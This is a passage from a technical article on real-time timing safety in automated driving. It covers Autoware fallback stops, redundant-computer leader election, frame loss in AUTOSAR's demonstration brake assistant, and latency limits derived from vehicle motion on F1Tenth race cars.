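| 99% | 229 ms |
| 95% | 198 ms |
| 90% | 183 ms |

The 100% threshold gives the longest warning time but also the most false alarms, so it isn't necessarily the best. The method still caught almost every deadline miss at 99%, but it failed to predict up to 5% of them at 90%. Toba and Azumi point out that a car at 60 km/h travels 3.3 m in the 198 ms gained at the 95% threshold.

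The test used a simulated computer that was overloaded to produce enough deadline misses, with worst-case execution times adding up to about three times its capacity. Misses should be far rarer in a real car, which makes false alarms a bigger problem. At ten passes a second and one miss in a million passes, a real miss happens about once in 28 hours. If the detector gives a false alarm on one pass in a thousand, the car has 36 false alarms an hour. Each could cause an unnecessary stop in traffic, with a risk of a rear-end collision.

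A fixed threshold applies the same compromise everywhere. *Enhancing Deadline Miss Early Detection for DAG Tasks with Variable Probabilistic Thresholds* (2026), a follow-up by Toba, Baruah and Azumi, lets the threshold vary. Both approaches still need ordinary time-outs, because a check at the start of a run cannot catch a program that starts on time and then hangs.

### Leaving the fallback

A minimal-risk manoeuvre (MRM) succeeds if it brings the vehicle into a safe condition. If it fails, Autoware generally switches to another type of stop. Once the fault has cleared, the MRM state returns to normal, even if the vehicle has not yet stopped.

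Two settings can prevent this return to normal. Emergency holding, which is off by default, keeps the car in the emergency state. The other setting prevents the return if the emergency has lasted more than five seconds. Autoware's documentation does not specify whether the five-second limit applies while emergency holding is off.

Autoware requires only that the fault be gone before the car abandons a stop, and neither setting adds a minimum wait. A fault that appears and disappears repeatedly could make the car start and abandon one stop after another. Requiring the diagnostics to remain in order for a minimum time would prevent this. The sign-reading car's R9 has a minimum wait of 500 ms before reversion, although it does not require the obstacle to be gone.

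Holding the emergency state also helps engineers find its cause. According to the documentation of an older program, TIER IV's *emergency_handler*, the error information disappears when the system recovers, so a brief fault can be hard to trace.

A person can also take over. An explicit request for the driver to take over is planned for Autoware but has not been released. For now, Autoware's *Vehicle operation* page advises developers to treat any MRM state other than normal as a request for manual driving. UN Regulation No. 157 sets legal rules for such handovers and stops.

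Changing the operation mode also takes time, and Autoware cannot always guarantee safety during the change, for example if someone switches to autonomous mode while the car is going too fast. The person who requested the change is responsible for safety until it is complete. According to TIER IV's *autoware_operation_mode_transition_manager* page, the previous operator remains in control until then. If the change fails, Autoware returns to the previous mode.

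### Only one computer may command the car

The normal planner, the MRM and a remote operator may all send commands at the same time. The gate forwards only one control command, so it enforces an exclusion constraint. The exception, according to Autoware's *vehicle_cmd_gate* page, is that the indicators, hazard lights and gear keep their old commands after a mode change until new ones arrive.

The constraint applies to each actuator separately. In one control mode, the vehicle accepts Autoware's steering commands but ignores its speed commands, and in another, Autoware controls only the speed. There are three further modes, called disengaged, no command and not ready, for which Autoware's interface documentation leaves open what the vehicle will obey. An exclusion rule for the whole vehicle would have to cover those three modes too.

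The gate cannot help if its own computer fails. Yano and Azumi describe a configuration in which a second computer runs copies of parts of the localization, planning and control software. It can stop the car by dead reckoning, which means estimating the car's position from its own motion. Two computers are now able to command the car, and exactly one of them must do so at any time. This combines an exclusion constraint (never two) with a requirement that there is always at least one. For two computers, the exclusion constraint in UPPAAL's notation is:

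```
A[] !(mainLeads && backupLeads)
```

The rule is hard to follow when the link between the computers fails, because neither can detect whether the other has crashed. Both could then take command, or both could give it up and leave the car with no computer in command. They need another source of information, such as a second link or a third device.

TIER IV engineers address this with a leader-election algorithm, by which computers agree which of them is in charge. Kambe, Kurihara and colleagues (2025), in *Redundant Autonomous Driving System with Formally Verified Leader Election Algorithm*, designed it to handle any single failure, including the loss of a network link. They chose formal verification partly because distributed algorithms are hard to test, since a fault may appear only when messages arrive in an unusual order.

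The verification included both safety, which rules out bad states such as two leaders at once, and liveness, which requires something to happen eventually, such as the election of a new leader. The guarantee holds only for single failures, so it would not cover a power fault that disables a computer and a link together.

Any proof of this kind also depends on its assumptions about message delays. Suppose the computers treat a leader as failed after 50 ms of silence, but a message sometimes takes 80 ms. A backup could then take over while the old leader is still sending commands, and a proof that assumes faster messages would not cover this case.

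Liveness guarantees only that the election ends eventually, so an election that takes ten seconds would satisfy it but exceed the time budget. In the example with the 300 ms time-out, the election would have to finish within the remaining 460 ms. Kambe and colleagues found the election's speed reasonable in simulation, but a safety argument needs an upper limit on the election time for the actual computers and network. In their experiments, the complete system also stopped the car within its lane on curved roads, despite the limited computing power available for the stop.

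Formal proofs can cover other parts of a redundant design. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (Fu et al., 2020) proves that a model of a redundant driving system meets five safety requirements. The model is written in mCRL2, a language for describing programs that communicate with one another.

According to Autoware's documentation, the program that switches modes reports separately whether the Autoware system has selected the right computer, whether it has selected the right command source, and whether the vehicle interface is using the new mode. A change of command involves all three steps, and a correct election covers only the first.

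### No analysis covers the whole sequence

If the MRM shares a processor with the normal software, the overload that caused the missed deadline may also delay the stop. Yano and Azumi therefore want the MRM to have the highest safety priority, above normal driving functions and well above logging. A separate computer for each priority level would isolate the levels but use more space, power and money. Standard ROS 2 on Linux can only partly isolate them on shared hardware.

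*Probabilistic Schedulability Analysis for Mixed-Criticality DAG Tasks on Multiprocessors* (Takahashi, Yano and Azumi, 2026) presents a method for calculating how to share processor cores between programs of different importance while keeping the probability of a missed deadline below a chosen limit. On artificial workloads, the method needed up to 36% fewer cores than one based on fixed worst-case times. It does not determine when the car should start a minimal-risk manoeuvre.

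*Awkernel* (2026) describes a real-time operating system that runs the programs of Autoware's minimal-risk manoeuvre as a single task. With recorded simulator data as input, its path stayed within 0.29 m of Autoware's in the one direction compared. The paths differed because Awkernel starts each step only when all its inputs have arrived, whereas Autoware also starts some steps by timer or when a single message arrives. The test compared paths, so it does not show how quickly the car would begin to stop after a fault.

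Yano and Azumi know of no model that covers detection, the mode change and the timing of the MRM together. Adding up separate results, as in the table for the 50 km/h car, can underestimate the total because the stages affect one another. When the MRM starts, the normal programs may still be finishing their last runs, so the processor briefly has to run both. If this delays the brakes by another 100 ms, the detector has to warn 100 ms earlier, when its prediction of a missed deadline is less certain, which leads to more false alarms and more mode changes.

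## The AUTOSAR brake assistant: dropped and mismatched frames

Autoware's fallback starts when a program runs late. A demonstration brake assistant from the AUTOSAR consortium can lose camera frames, or combine data from two different frames, even when every program starts and finishes on time, so a deadline monitor would not report the problem.

AUTOSAR maintains two standards for car software. According to AUTOSAR's *Classic Platform Release Overview* (2025), the Classic Platform is for embedded systems with hard real-time limits, and the Adaptive Platform is for high-performance computers that handle tasks such as highly automated driving. The brake assistant runs on the Adaptive Platform, where programs called software components offer one another services and exchange messages.

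### AUTOSAR's timing constraints

Both platforms have Timing Extensions, which companies developing different parts of a car can use to agree on timing requirements before the software exists. AUTOSAR's *Specification of Timing Extensions for Adaptive Platform* (2025) is built on events and event chains, as is TADL2. Peraldi-Frati, Goknil and colleagues note that AUTOSAR and EAST-ADL both adopted TADL2's predecessor.

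| Constraint | Applies to | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic triggering | One event | For some reference time *r*, the *n*th occurrence falls between *r* + (*n* − 1)·*P* and *r* + (*n* − 1)·*P* + *J*, where *P* is the period and *J* the jitter |
| Sporadic triggering | One event | Successive occurrences are at least a minimum and at most a maximum time apart |
| Latency (reaction) | An event chain | The time from a given stimulus to the first corresponding response is within limits |
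| Latency (age) | An event chain | The time from the latest stimulus to a given response is within limits |
| Age | The arrival of data, even from an unknown sender | The data is neither too new nor too old |
| Synchronization | Two or more events or chains | The events all occur within a given tolerance, in any order |
| Offset | Two events, which need not be cause and effect | If the target event occurs, it does so within a minimum and maximum time after the source event |
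| Execution order | Pieces of software | They run in a specified order |

The Adaptive document mentions execution-order constraints in its overview but does not define them. AUTOSAR's *Specification of Timing Extensions for Classic Platform* (2024) covers them in ordinary, hierarchical and repetitive forms. The Adaptive definitions also have draft status, so AUTOSAR may change them without keeping them compatible with older versions.

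In the periodic constraint, all time windows are measured from the same reference time, so small delays cannot add up. If a camera has a period of 50 ms and a jitter of 5 ms, its hundredth frame must still fall within a 5 ms window.

The text of the constraint also sets a minimum gap between occurrences, but the formula requires every gap to be *at most* that minimum. One of AUTOSAR's examples is an event with a period of 6 ms, a jitter of 2 ms and a minimum gap of 1 ms. Its gaps are always at least 4 ms, so it satisfies the text but cannot satisfy the formula. A tool built from the formula would check the wrong requirement, as with the stop-sign rule of the sign-reading car.

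### Can AUTOSAR ban two modes at once?

None of these constraints forbids two driving modes from being active at the same time. They restrict when events happen, but a mode is a state that lasts. A synchronization constraint makes events happen close together, which is nearly the opposite of an exclusion. An execution-order constraint can make one program run before another, but the first program's mode may still be on when the second runs.

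An engineer can get closer with a *complex event*, which AUTOSAR defines by a logical expression. The function `TIMEX_modeActive` tests whether a mode is active. In simplified notation, the following event occurs when the car enters right-turn mode while left-turn mode is active:

```
TIMEX_occurs(enterRight) && TIMEX_modeActive(left)
```

A second event would cover the opposite order. The engineer then has to require that neither event ever occurs, but AUTOSAR has no constraint for this. The closest is the burst constraint, which limits how often an event may occur in a given interval. Its parameter rules permit a maximum of zero, but its description is written for a maximum of at least one, so a tool might reject the zero or interpret it differently.

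A reversion limit is easier to write, using the offset constraint. The sporadic constraint does not fit, as in TADL2. For the sign-reading car, the source event would be entering emergency stop, the target event would be returning to automatic running, and the minimum offset would be 500 ms. If the car has made several emergency stops, the engineer must also specify that the time counts from the latest one, because AUTOSAR's definition does not specify which one to use.

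### Five components with one-slot buffers

AUTOSAR publishes the brake assistant as part of its Adaptive Platform Demonstrator, a sample implementation of the standard. It is not meant for use in real cars. Menard, Goens and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving Determinism in Adaptive AUTOSAR*, call it the most realistic of the demonstrator's applications. Five components form a pipeline:

1. *Video Provider* captures a frame about every 50 ms and sends it to a second computer, which runs the other four components.
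2. *Video Adapter* receives the frame and passes it on.
3. *Preprocessing* finds the lane in which the car is travelling.
4. *Computer Vision* receives the frame and the lane data, and detects vehicles in the lane and their distance.
5. *EBA*, the emergency brake assistant, decides whether to brake.

A component stores each incoming message in a buffer with room for one item, so a new message overwrites an unread one. The operating system wakes the component every 50 ms. The component then reads its buffer, does its work and sends the result. If the buffer is empty, it does nothing until the next wake-up and reports no error.

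In this invented example, Preprocessing wakes at 0, 50, 100, 150 and 200 ms, and Computer Vision wakes 30 ms later each time. Preprocessing takes 22 to 37 ms, depending on the image, and sends the lane data 4 ms after the frame. Computer Vision does nothing if either the frame or the lane data is missing.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 22 and 26 ms | Frame 1 and its lane data arrive at Computer Vision |
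| 30 ms | Computer Vision processes frame 1 with the correct lane data |
| 80 ms | Computer Vision wakes, finds its buffers empty and does nothing |
| 83 and 87 ms | Frame 2 and its lane data arrive |
| 122 and 126 ms | Frame 3 and its lane data arrive and overwrite those of frame 2 |
| 130 ms | Computer Vision processes frame 3; **frame 2 is lost** |
| 178 ms | Frame 4 arrives |
| 180 ms | Computer Vision wakes, finds no lane data and does nothing |
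| 182 ms | The lane data for frame 4 arrives |
| 228 ms | Frame 5 arrives and overwrites frame 4 |
| 230 ms | Computer Vision processes **frame 5 with the lane data for frame 4** |
| 232 ms | The lane data for frame 5 arrives |

Both components wake exactly every 50 ms, and Preprocessing always finishes well before its next wake-up. Even so, Computer Vision has processed only three of five frames, one of them with the wrong lane data. If the timing stays as it was for frame 5, each later frame also gets the lane data of the frame before it. In a bend, this could make a vehicle near the edge of the lane appear to be on the wrong side of the line.

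Most of AUTOSAR's constraints would not reveal these errors. The wake-ups satisfy a periodic constraint with no jitter. A synchronization constraint with a 5 ms tolerance also holds, because each frame arrives 4 ms before its own lane data and the constraint covers only arrival times, not which data the component combines. An age constraint allows the loss of frame 2 because, as AUTOSAR explains, it is based on the assumption that the latest value is best and permits overwriting. A reaction constraint would detect the loss only if the response must come from frame 2 itself rather than any later frame.

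Data is lost here even though the sender and receiver have the same period, because messages arrive close to when the receiver reads its buffers, sometimes just before and sometimes just after. AUTOSAR's explanation of lost data also doesn't cover this case, since it attributes the loss to a receiver with a longer period than the sender.

### The same software, 0.018% or 22% errors

Menard and colleagues added code to the brake assistant to count lost inputs and mismatches. They ran it on two small computers that the demonstrator officially supports, connected by an Ethernet switch. In each of 20 runs, the assistant processed 100,000 frames, which takes about 83 minutes at 50 ms per frame.

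| | Error rate | Errors at 20 frames a second |
|---|---|---|
| Best run | 0.018% | One about every five minutes |
| Mean of 20 runs | 5.60% | About one a second |
| Worst run | 22.25% | More than four a second |

The most common type of error also varied between runs. In most, Computer Vision lost the most frames. In others, the most common error was a lost frame at Preprocessing or a lost list of vehicles at EBA.

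The error rate seems to depend mainly on the offsets between the components' wake-up times. These offsets are set when the components start and are hard to control, so restarting the software can change the error rate by a factor of more than a thousand. In the example, if Computer Vision woke 45 ms after Preprocessing instead of 30 ms, every frame and its lane data would arrive before the wake-up, and there would be no errors.

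This makes the brake assistant very hard to test. A program is *deterministic* if the same initial state and the same inputs always lead to the same behaviour, and the brake assistant is not. All 100,000 frames in a run share one set of start-up offsets, so each run gives only one observation of the factor that matters most. A tester who happened to get the best run would see 18 errors and might trust the result too much because the sample is large. Even the full experiment, with two million frames, contains only 20 observations of the effect of the offsets.

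Changes to the code are also hard to judge. If the error rate rises from 2% to 8% after an update, the update may be the cause, or the components may have started at different times. When the assistant fails to brake in a test, replaying the recorded video may not reproduce the failure.

Menard and colleagues trace the problem to three features of the Adaptive Platform. Components may run several threads (parallel strands of a program) whose order is not fixed, the standard does not define the order in which components handle incoming messages, and message delivery times vary. In a smaller example, a client tells a server to set a number, add to it and return the result. Handled in the order written, these requests give 3, but the program printed four different results because the server could handle them in any order.

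The standard offered a partial remedy, the *deterministic client*, which makes a single component deterministic, but several such components can still exchange messages in an unpredictable order.

### Repairing the assistant with time-stamped messages

Menard and colleagues rebuilt the brake assistant with *reactors*, software components that handle events in the order of their time stamps, called tags. Video Adapter tags each frame with its arrival time. Each later component runs when a tagged message is due rather than on its own 50 ms timer.

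A receiver must not handle a message while one with an earlier tag could still be on its way. The length of the wait follows from three limits:

- *D* is the sender's deadline. A component that handles an event with tag *t* must send its result by *t + D*.
- *L* is the longest time a message can take to arrive.
- *E* is the largest possible difference between the clocks of the two computers.

The receiver handles the message when its own clock reaches

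t + D + L + E

By then, any message with an earlier tag has arrived, so the processing order no longer depends on which message was faster. This time also becomes the new tag, and the next component's deadline counts from it.

For the brake assistant, Menard and colleagues set the deadlines to 5 ms for Video Adapter, 25 ms each for Preprocessing and Computer Vision, and 5 ms for EBA. They allowed 5 ms for each message. *E* is zero because the four components share a computer. If a frame arrives at 0 ms, the schedule is:

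| Component | Starts | Deadline for its result | Next component starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video Adapter | 0 ms | 5 ms | 10 ms |
| Preprocessing | 10 ms | 35 ms | 40 ms |
| Computer Vision | 40 ms | 65 ms | 70 ms |
| EBA | 70 ms | 75 ms | – |

The brake decision thus comes at most 75 ms after the frame arrives, and a car at 50 km/h travels 1 m in that time. Waiting for the next frame can add up to 50 ms, so the reaction time can reach 125 ms, not counting the delays of the camera and the brakes.

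Computer Vision now requires a frame and lane data with the same tag, and treats it as an error if only one is present, so it can no longer silently combine frame 5 with the lane data for frame 4. Menard and colleagues report that the rebuilt assistant ran correctly and deterministically on the same hardware. The conversion required few code changes because the original already separated calculations from communication.

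Processing becomes deterministic once a frame is tagged. The frame's arrival time still varies, but it is now an input that engineers can record. If they replay the frames with their original tags, the software should process them in the same order every time. A faulty recognition program would then fail the same way on every replay, which makes the fault easier to find.

### What the repair costs and assumes

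The main drawback is the waiting time. If Preprocessing finishes in 10 ms instead of 25 ms, Computer Vision still starts at 40 ms, so the typical delay is close to the longest one.

The original design can be even slower, because a message may wait almost 50 ms for each of the four components to wake up. With the same limits for computing and messages, the bound used for Autoware gives 4 × 50 + 60 + 15 = 275 ms, not counting any extra delay from missing lane data. The original may also take less than 75 ms, depending on the offsets. Menard and colleagues did not publish measured latencies for either version.

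The tags also have to travel with the messages, but AUTOSAR has no standard way to do this. Menard and colleagues modified the messaging library to attach them, which the standard permits. By default, a rebuilt component reports an error when it receives an untagged message. It can instead tag such messages on arrival, so a manufacturer could convert one component at a time, but the order of those messages would remain unpredictable.

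The repair works only if each deadline covers the component's worst-case execution time and no message takes longer than the assumed maximum. The published values are estimates, and Menard and colleagues note that a proper analysis of execution times would give more precise ones. Such an analysis is difficult for recognition software, as Autoware shows. The 75 ms is therefore a requirement, and the experiment does not prove that the software will always meet it.

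However, the software now detects when an estimate is wrong. If Computer Vision takes 30 ms instead of 25, it misses its deadline, and a designer could use the resulting error to start a minimal-risk manoeuvre. A designer can also accept occasional errors in return for a faster response. Cutting the deadline for Computer Vision to 15 ms would reduce the total to 65 ms, but every frame that takes longer than 15 ms would cause an error. The original assistant has a similar trade-off between delay and errors, but its designer cannot see or control it.

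### Logical execution time

AUTOSAR's Classic Platform has another way to make software deterministic, called logical execution time (LET). Under LET, tasks exchange data only at the start and end of fixed intervals. When one interval ends at the same moment another begins, all outputs become available before any task reads its inputs.

Suppose all four components on the second computer have LET intervals of 50 ms that start together. Preprocessing starts on frame 2 at 50 ms and publishes the frame and its lane data at 100 ms, whether it took 22 or 37 ms. Computer Vision reads both at 100 ms. Neither can arrive late or overwrite an unread item, so no frames are dropped or mismatched.

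The drawback is a longer delay. Four intervals take 200 ms, and a frame may wait up to 50 ms for the first one to start, so the brake decision can come 250 ms after the frame arrives. A car at 50 km/h travels 3.5 m in that time, compared with 1 m during the reactor version's delay. Shorter intervals would reduce the delay, but each must still be at least as long as the task's worst-case execution time.

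Menard and colleagues argue that LET suits the periodic tasks of the Classic Platform better than the message-driven components of the Adaptive Platform. With reactors, the intervals do not have to line up, and only the deadlines tie the software to real time. Under LET, an overrun counts as a system failure, whereas a reactor reports an error that the application can handle. But LET fixes when outputs appear, which is useful for control software that has to compensate for a known delay.

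LET originally assumed that passing data takes almost no time, which isn't true of messages between computers. *System-level* LET (SL-LET) therefore gives each network transfer its own fixed interval and allows for a limited difference between the computers' clocks. *Modeling the SL-LET paradigm in AUTOSAR Adaptive* (Bellassai, Sciangula and colleagues) adds SL-LET to the brake assistant in three ways and tests it on two Raspberry Pi computers. In the paper's version of the brake assistant, Video Adapter and EBA run every 25 ms instead of every 50 ms.

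One variant uses high-priority tasks to send and receive data at exact times, which removed the variation in both. A second puts a time stamp in each message to mark when the receiver may use the data. Sending times still varied, but each run of a component read the result of the corresponding run of its predecessor. This is enough to prevent the mismatches in the example, without the overhead of the high-priority tasks. The third variant uses high-priority tasks within a computer and time stamps between computers.

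Bellassai and colleagues measured variation in timing and did not count lost or mismatched frames, so their results cannot be compared directly with the error rates of 0.018% to 22.25%. They left the overhead of the three variants for later work.

### What AUTOSAR had adopted by 2026

The Classic Platform has supported LET since 2018. AUTOSAR added SL-LET in 2022 and substantially reworked it in 2024.

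The November 2025 edition of the Adaptive Platform's Timing Extensions still restricts LET to the Classic Platform. The document has included an event type for SL-LET since 2022, but according to Bellassai and colleagues, this covers only the periodic activation of components, not the rules for when data becomes visible. AUTOSAR lists no content changes to the document in 2024 or 2025.

AUTOSAR's later plans do not suggest a quick change. Its *Release Event R26-11* lists topics for the 3 December 2026 presentation of its next release, including security, communication and a common implementation of the Adaptive Platform, but not timing or determinism. Both repairs of the brake assistant remain research software. Menard and colleagues have published the code of their reactor framework. Bellassai and colleagues, some of whom work at the software company Evidence, built their SL-LET version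 as a prototype for a future addition to the standard.

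## A small race car: deriving latency limits from vehicle motion

The rebuilt brake assistant decides within 75 ms, a limit its designers set. Whether that is soon enough to prevent a crash depends on how the vehicle moves, which a model of the software alone leaves out. Researchers have studied software and motion together on F1Tenth cars, self-driving race cars at one-tenth scale. The typical car described in *Optimizing Real-Time Performances for Timed-Loop Racing under F1TENTH* (2022) has a small Nvidia computer and a lidar with a 10 m range that scans 40 times a second. Its programs communicate through ROS 2, as Autoware's do.

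### One limit for every situation

Engineers usually use control theory to find the longest delay at which the vehicle still behaves safely, then design the software and check it against that limit. In *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, Xu, Ganguli and colleagues trace this two-step approach to the assumption that control software never misses a deadline.

A single latency limit has to suit the worst situation the car may meet, so most of the time it is stricter than necessary. If the car is travelling at 50 km/h and a pedestrian may be 15 or 20 m ahead, the limit has to be 88 ms to cover the 15 m case, although 448 ms would be enough at 20 m.

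Yi, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Energy-Efficient Adaptive System Reconfiguration for Dynamic Deadlines in Autonomous Driving*, let the deadline vary with speed. They limit the distance a vehicle may travel between sensing and acting. If that distance is λ and the vehicle can accelerate at up to *a*, the deadline at speed *v* is

d(v) = (√(v² + 2λa) − v)/a

With the paper's example values of 20 m for distance and 2.5 m/s² for acceleration, the deadline is about 1,290 ms at 50 km/h and 700 ms at 100 km/h. In simulations, slowing the processor whenever the deadline was long cut energy use by up to 46%.

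### How often a cruise control must act

*Soteria* (Wilson, Al Arafat and colleagues, 2025) goes further and tests the software in the surroundings where the vehicle will drive. The method has two parts, both built in UPPAAL. The first models the programs and the scheduler, and finds the longest latency from the release of the first program in a chain to the completion of the last. The second models the controller, the vehicle's motion and the surroundings, and estimates how often the vehicle crashes when that latency is applied to the controller.

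The introductory example is a cruise control that tries to stay one second behind another car. The leading car speeds up and slows down at random, and sometimes brakes hard at 6 m/s². The control program takes 10 ms and may have to wait 5 ms for another program, so its latency is always 15 ms. Only its period changes between tests. The longest reaction time is the period plus the latency.

| Control program runs | Longest reaction time | Crashes at up to 30 mph (48 km/h) | At up to 40 mph (64 km/h) | At up to 50 mph (80 km/h) |
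|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once a second | 1,015 ms | 0% | 4.39% | 14.01% |
| Twice a second | 515 ms | 0% | 0% | 0.22% |
| Five times a second | 215 ms | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are the lower ends of 95% confidence intervals, so a zero does not rule out crashes.

Under the stopping-distance formula, a follower that brakes as hard as the leader has the full second to react at any speed. But the simulated car crashed at 50 mph with a reaction time of about half a second, probably because its controller corrects the gap gradually instead of braking at full force, which the formula doesn't account for.

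In a second test, Wilson and colleagues varied how hard the leading car brakes. For a car that stops almost instantly, as if it had hit a solid object, they write that five control runs a second are enough to prevent every crash. But their table shows a crash rate of at least 0.40% at five runs a second, and zero only at ten. If the table is right, an engineer who relied on the text would choose half the necessary rate.

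### Latency limits on ten tracks

In the main study, an F1Tenth car follows the centre line of a known track by steering towards a point a set distance ahead. Three programs read the sensors, compute a command and send it to the motors. In one example they take 30 ms in total, and an unrelated chain on the same processor raises the longest latency to 50 ms. The 50 ms figure comes from using UPPAAL to search every state of a model of ROS 2's default executor, so it is exact for that model.

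Wilson and colleagues model the car's motion as that of a bicycle with a position, speed, heading and steering angle. They count the car as crashed when its distance from the centre line exceeds half the width of the track. A car scraping the wall would therefore count as safe, unless the track width in the model already allows for the width of the car. UPPAAL cannot search such continuous motion exhaustively, so it simulates many runs from random points on the centre line.

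The tracks are ten scaled-down Formula 1 circuits. Wilson and colleagues generated 100 random workloads in which the driving programs run every 40 ms, and published detailed results for ten of them. They tested each workload with two latencies, the exact one from UPPAAL and a higher one from an analytical formula.

| Longest latency | Tracks on which the car drives safely |
|---|---|
| 34 to 46 ms | All ten |
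| 48 ms | Nine (all except the Nürburgring) |
| 50 ms | Five |
| 52 ms | None, one or two, depending on the workload |
| 56 and 58 ms | None |
| 60 ms | None or one (Sochi), depending on the workload |
| 62 to 70 ms | None |

A single limit for all ten tracks would be about 46 ms, although the car can drive safely at Sochi with 60 ms in one workload. These limits exclude the wait for the next run, which can last up to one 40 ms period, so a latency of 46 ms can mean a reaction time of up to 86 ms.

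The accuracy of the timing analysis can matter as much as the track. For one workload, UPPAAL gave a latency of 34 ms and the formula gave 64 ms, so the software passed on all ten tracks by the first method and failed on all ten by the second.

The longest latency does not by itself determine whether a workload is safe. At Sochi, one workload was safe at 60 ms and another was unsafe at 52 ms. The workloads also differ in how long the driving programs run, which the motion model takes into account, and random sampling may explain some of the difference. In a separate test, Wilson and colleagues found that a car that is safe at its longest latency stays safe at shorter ones. They note that simulation supports this with high confidence but does not guarantee it.

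Wilson and colleagues report no verification times. They describe their timing search as needing more computation than a formula, and they used only periods divisible by 10 ms to keep it manageable. An earlier study gives an idea of how long verification can take when the motion, too, must be checked by more than random sampling. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, verified a neural network that steers an F1Tenth car from lidar readings. They covered seven seconds of driving, used 41 lidar rays instead of the 1,081 in a full scan, and divided the possible starting positions into 100 strips, each 2 mm wide. Each strip took 3.3 hours on average, and two did not finish within 24 hours.

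### Faster software near obstacles

If the tolerable delay varies along a track, the software can run fast only where necessary. For *Physics-Informed Mixed-Criticality Scheduling for F1Tenth Cars with Preemptable ROS 2 Executors*, Wilson, Al Arafat and colleagues (2025) built a car with two scheduling modes. A scheduling mode, unlike a driving mode, determines which programs run and how often. Two dummy programs stand in for less important software.

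| | Running time | Period in slow mode | Period in fast mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving program | 15 ms | 100 ms | 25 ms |
| Health check | 1 ms | 25 ms | 25 ms |
| First dummy program | 21 ms | 40 ms | 80 ms |
| Second dummy program | 8 ms | 30 ms | Does not run |
| **Processor load** | | 98% | 90% |
| **Longest reaction time of the driving program** | | 170 ms | 41 ms |

Simulations of the car's motion had shown that it needs a reaction time of 45 ms to get round the track safely. Running the driving program every 25 ms achieves this, but with everything else unchanged, the processor load would be 143%. Fast mode reduces the load by slowing one dummy program and dropping the other.

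A neural network uses the lidar readings to predict the centre line for the next two metres. When the predicted line comes within 0.5 m of a visible obstacle or wall, the driving program requests fast mode. The scheduler switches modes only when no program is running or waiting. Switching at any other time could give a waiting program a new deadline that had already passed, or force the scheduler to stop a program before it finished.

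Wilson and colleagues modelled the scheduler in UPPAAL with mode changes that can come at any time. They used exhaustive searches to check that every program always meets its deadline, and to find four maximum values:

- the response time of each program
- its reaction time
- the age of the sensor data behind its output
- the time between two idle moments of the processor, which limits how long a mode change has to wait.

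The paper gives no value for the last one, but the running times and periods imply that the processor can stay busy for up to 199 ms in slow mode. On the real car, ROS 2 then takes up to one more old period (100 ms for the driving program) to apply the new period, so the whole change can take about 300 ms. At 2 m/s the car travels 0.6 m in that time, which is acceptable if it detects the obstacle near the far end of the two metres, but not if the obstacle appears half a metre ahead. Yi and colleagues found the same problem with their speed-dependent deadlines. Their software can switch to a longer deadline without missing any, but switching to a shorter one adds an unavoidable delay, so designers have to reserve a margin for it.

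To test whether the mode changes prevent crashes, Wilson and colleagues simulated 20-second drives from random positions and headings. The estimated crash probability was 48 to 68% in slow mode alone and 0.2 to 3.4% with mode changes. The interval for mode changes fits three crashes in about 255 runs, or one crash every 28 minutes of simulated driving. Some of the random starts may have left the car no way to avoid the wall.

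They then drove the real car towards barriers that narrowed a hallway.

| 20 runs each | Completed | Emergency stop without collision | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With mode changes | 17 | 3 | 0 |
| Slow mode only | 13 | 3 | 4 |

The result agrees with the simulation, but 40 runs is a small sample. If the mode changes had no effect, all four crashes would still occur in the slow-mode group about one time in twenty. Twenty runs without a crash are also consistent with a true crash rate of up to 14%.

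The longest reaction time measured in slow mode was 131 ms, below the calculated limit of 170 ms. In fast mode, most reaction times stayed within the calculated limit, but some exceeded it. The neural network occasionally ran longer than its assumed maximum of 15 ms, and the UPPAAL model did not include the time the operating system needs to switch between programs. UPPAAL's search was exhaustive, but it relied on assumed execution times that the real programs sometimes exceeded.

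### When to leave fast mode

A car close to the 0.5 m threshold could switch modes repeatedly as its predicted centre line shifts from scan to scan. Each return to slow mode would restore the 170 ms reaction time, and the next request would again have to wait for an idle moment.

The prototype therefore stays in fast mode until the car and the predicted line are both far enough from every visible obstacle. Wilson and colleagues do not give this distance. If it is also 0.5 m, the car can still switch back and forth between modes.

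Using two different thresholds, an approach called *hysteresis*, prevents this. Weng and Yun (2026) use it in simulated city traffic in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network …*. Their car switches to sharper camera images within 5 m of a traffic light and returns to coarser ones only when it is more than 15 m away, so a small error in the distance doesn't make it switch back. Here the mode for difficult places is the slower one, because sharper images show small traffic lights better but take longer to process. In one comparison, the car ran 15 red lights when it switched between resolutions and 42 when it used only coarse images.

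A minimum time in fast mode also helps. *Physics-Aware Mixed-Criticality Systems Design via End-to-End Verification of CPS* (Wilson, Al Arafat and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated forerunner of the prototype that cut its response time from 130 to 91 ms whenever the car strayed too far from the centre line. The car had to stay in the faster mode for at least "0.25 ms" and until it was back at a safe distance. The intended figure is probably 0.25 s, since the control program alone takes 40 ms. The car needed the faster mode for only 1.5 of every 100 seconds.

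This rule combines a minimum time with a condition, which the sign-reading car's R9 does not. None of the published UPPAAL queries for the later prototype checks the return to slow mode. The corrected form of R9 works here too, with a stopwatch `z` that restarts on each entry into fast mode and `switched` for an earlier entry:

```
A[] (slow && switched) imply z >= 250
```

It requires that whenever the car is in slow mode after using fast mode, it last entered fast mode at least 250 ms ago.

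### From a known track to an open road

The 46 ms limit does not apply to a road car, even on an enlarged copy of the same track. A small car that takes a curve with a radius of 1 m at 2 m/s needs a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s². If the car, the curve and the speed are all ten times larger, the required acceleration is 40 m/s², about four times what good road tyres can deliver. The road car therefore has to take the curve more slowly, and the tolerable delay changes with its speed.

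Tyres and brakes also need a better model. The bicycle model in SOTERIA ignores tyre slip, and Ivanov and colleagues consider a similar model reasonably accurate only below 5 m/s (18 km/h). A road car can slide on a wet surface, and its brakes take time to build up force. A latency limit derived without these effects may allow too much delay.

Perception delays can exceed the entire latency limit. SOTERIA's simulation gives the controller the car's exact position. *From Simulation to Reality* (Kellerman, 2026) describes tests by Xiangyiming Kong in which a real F1Tenth car's estimated position lagged its true position by an average of 226 ms. Two advanced controllers that had worked in simulation initially failed to complete a lap at their target speeds, mainly because of errors in the estimated position. One drove smoothly at up to 2 m/s after Kong filtered the position data, corrected for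 the delay and discouraged abrupt steering on straights.

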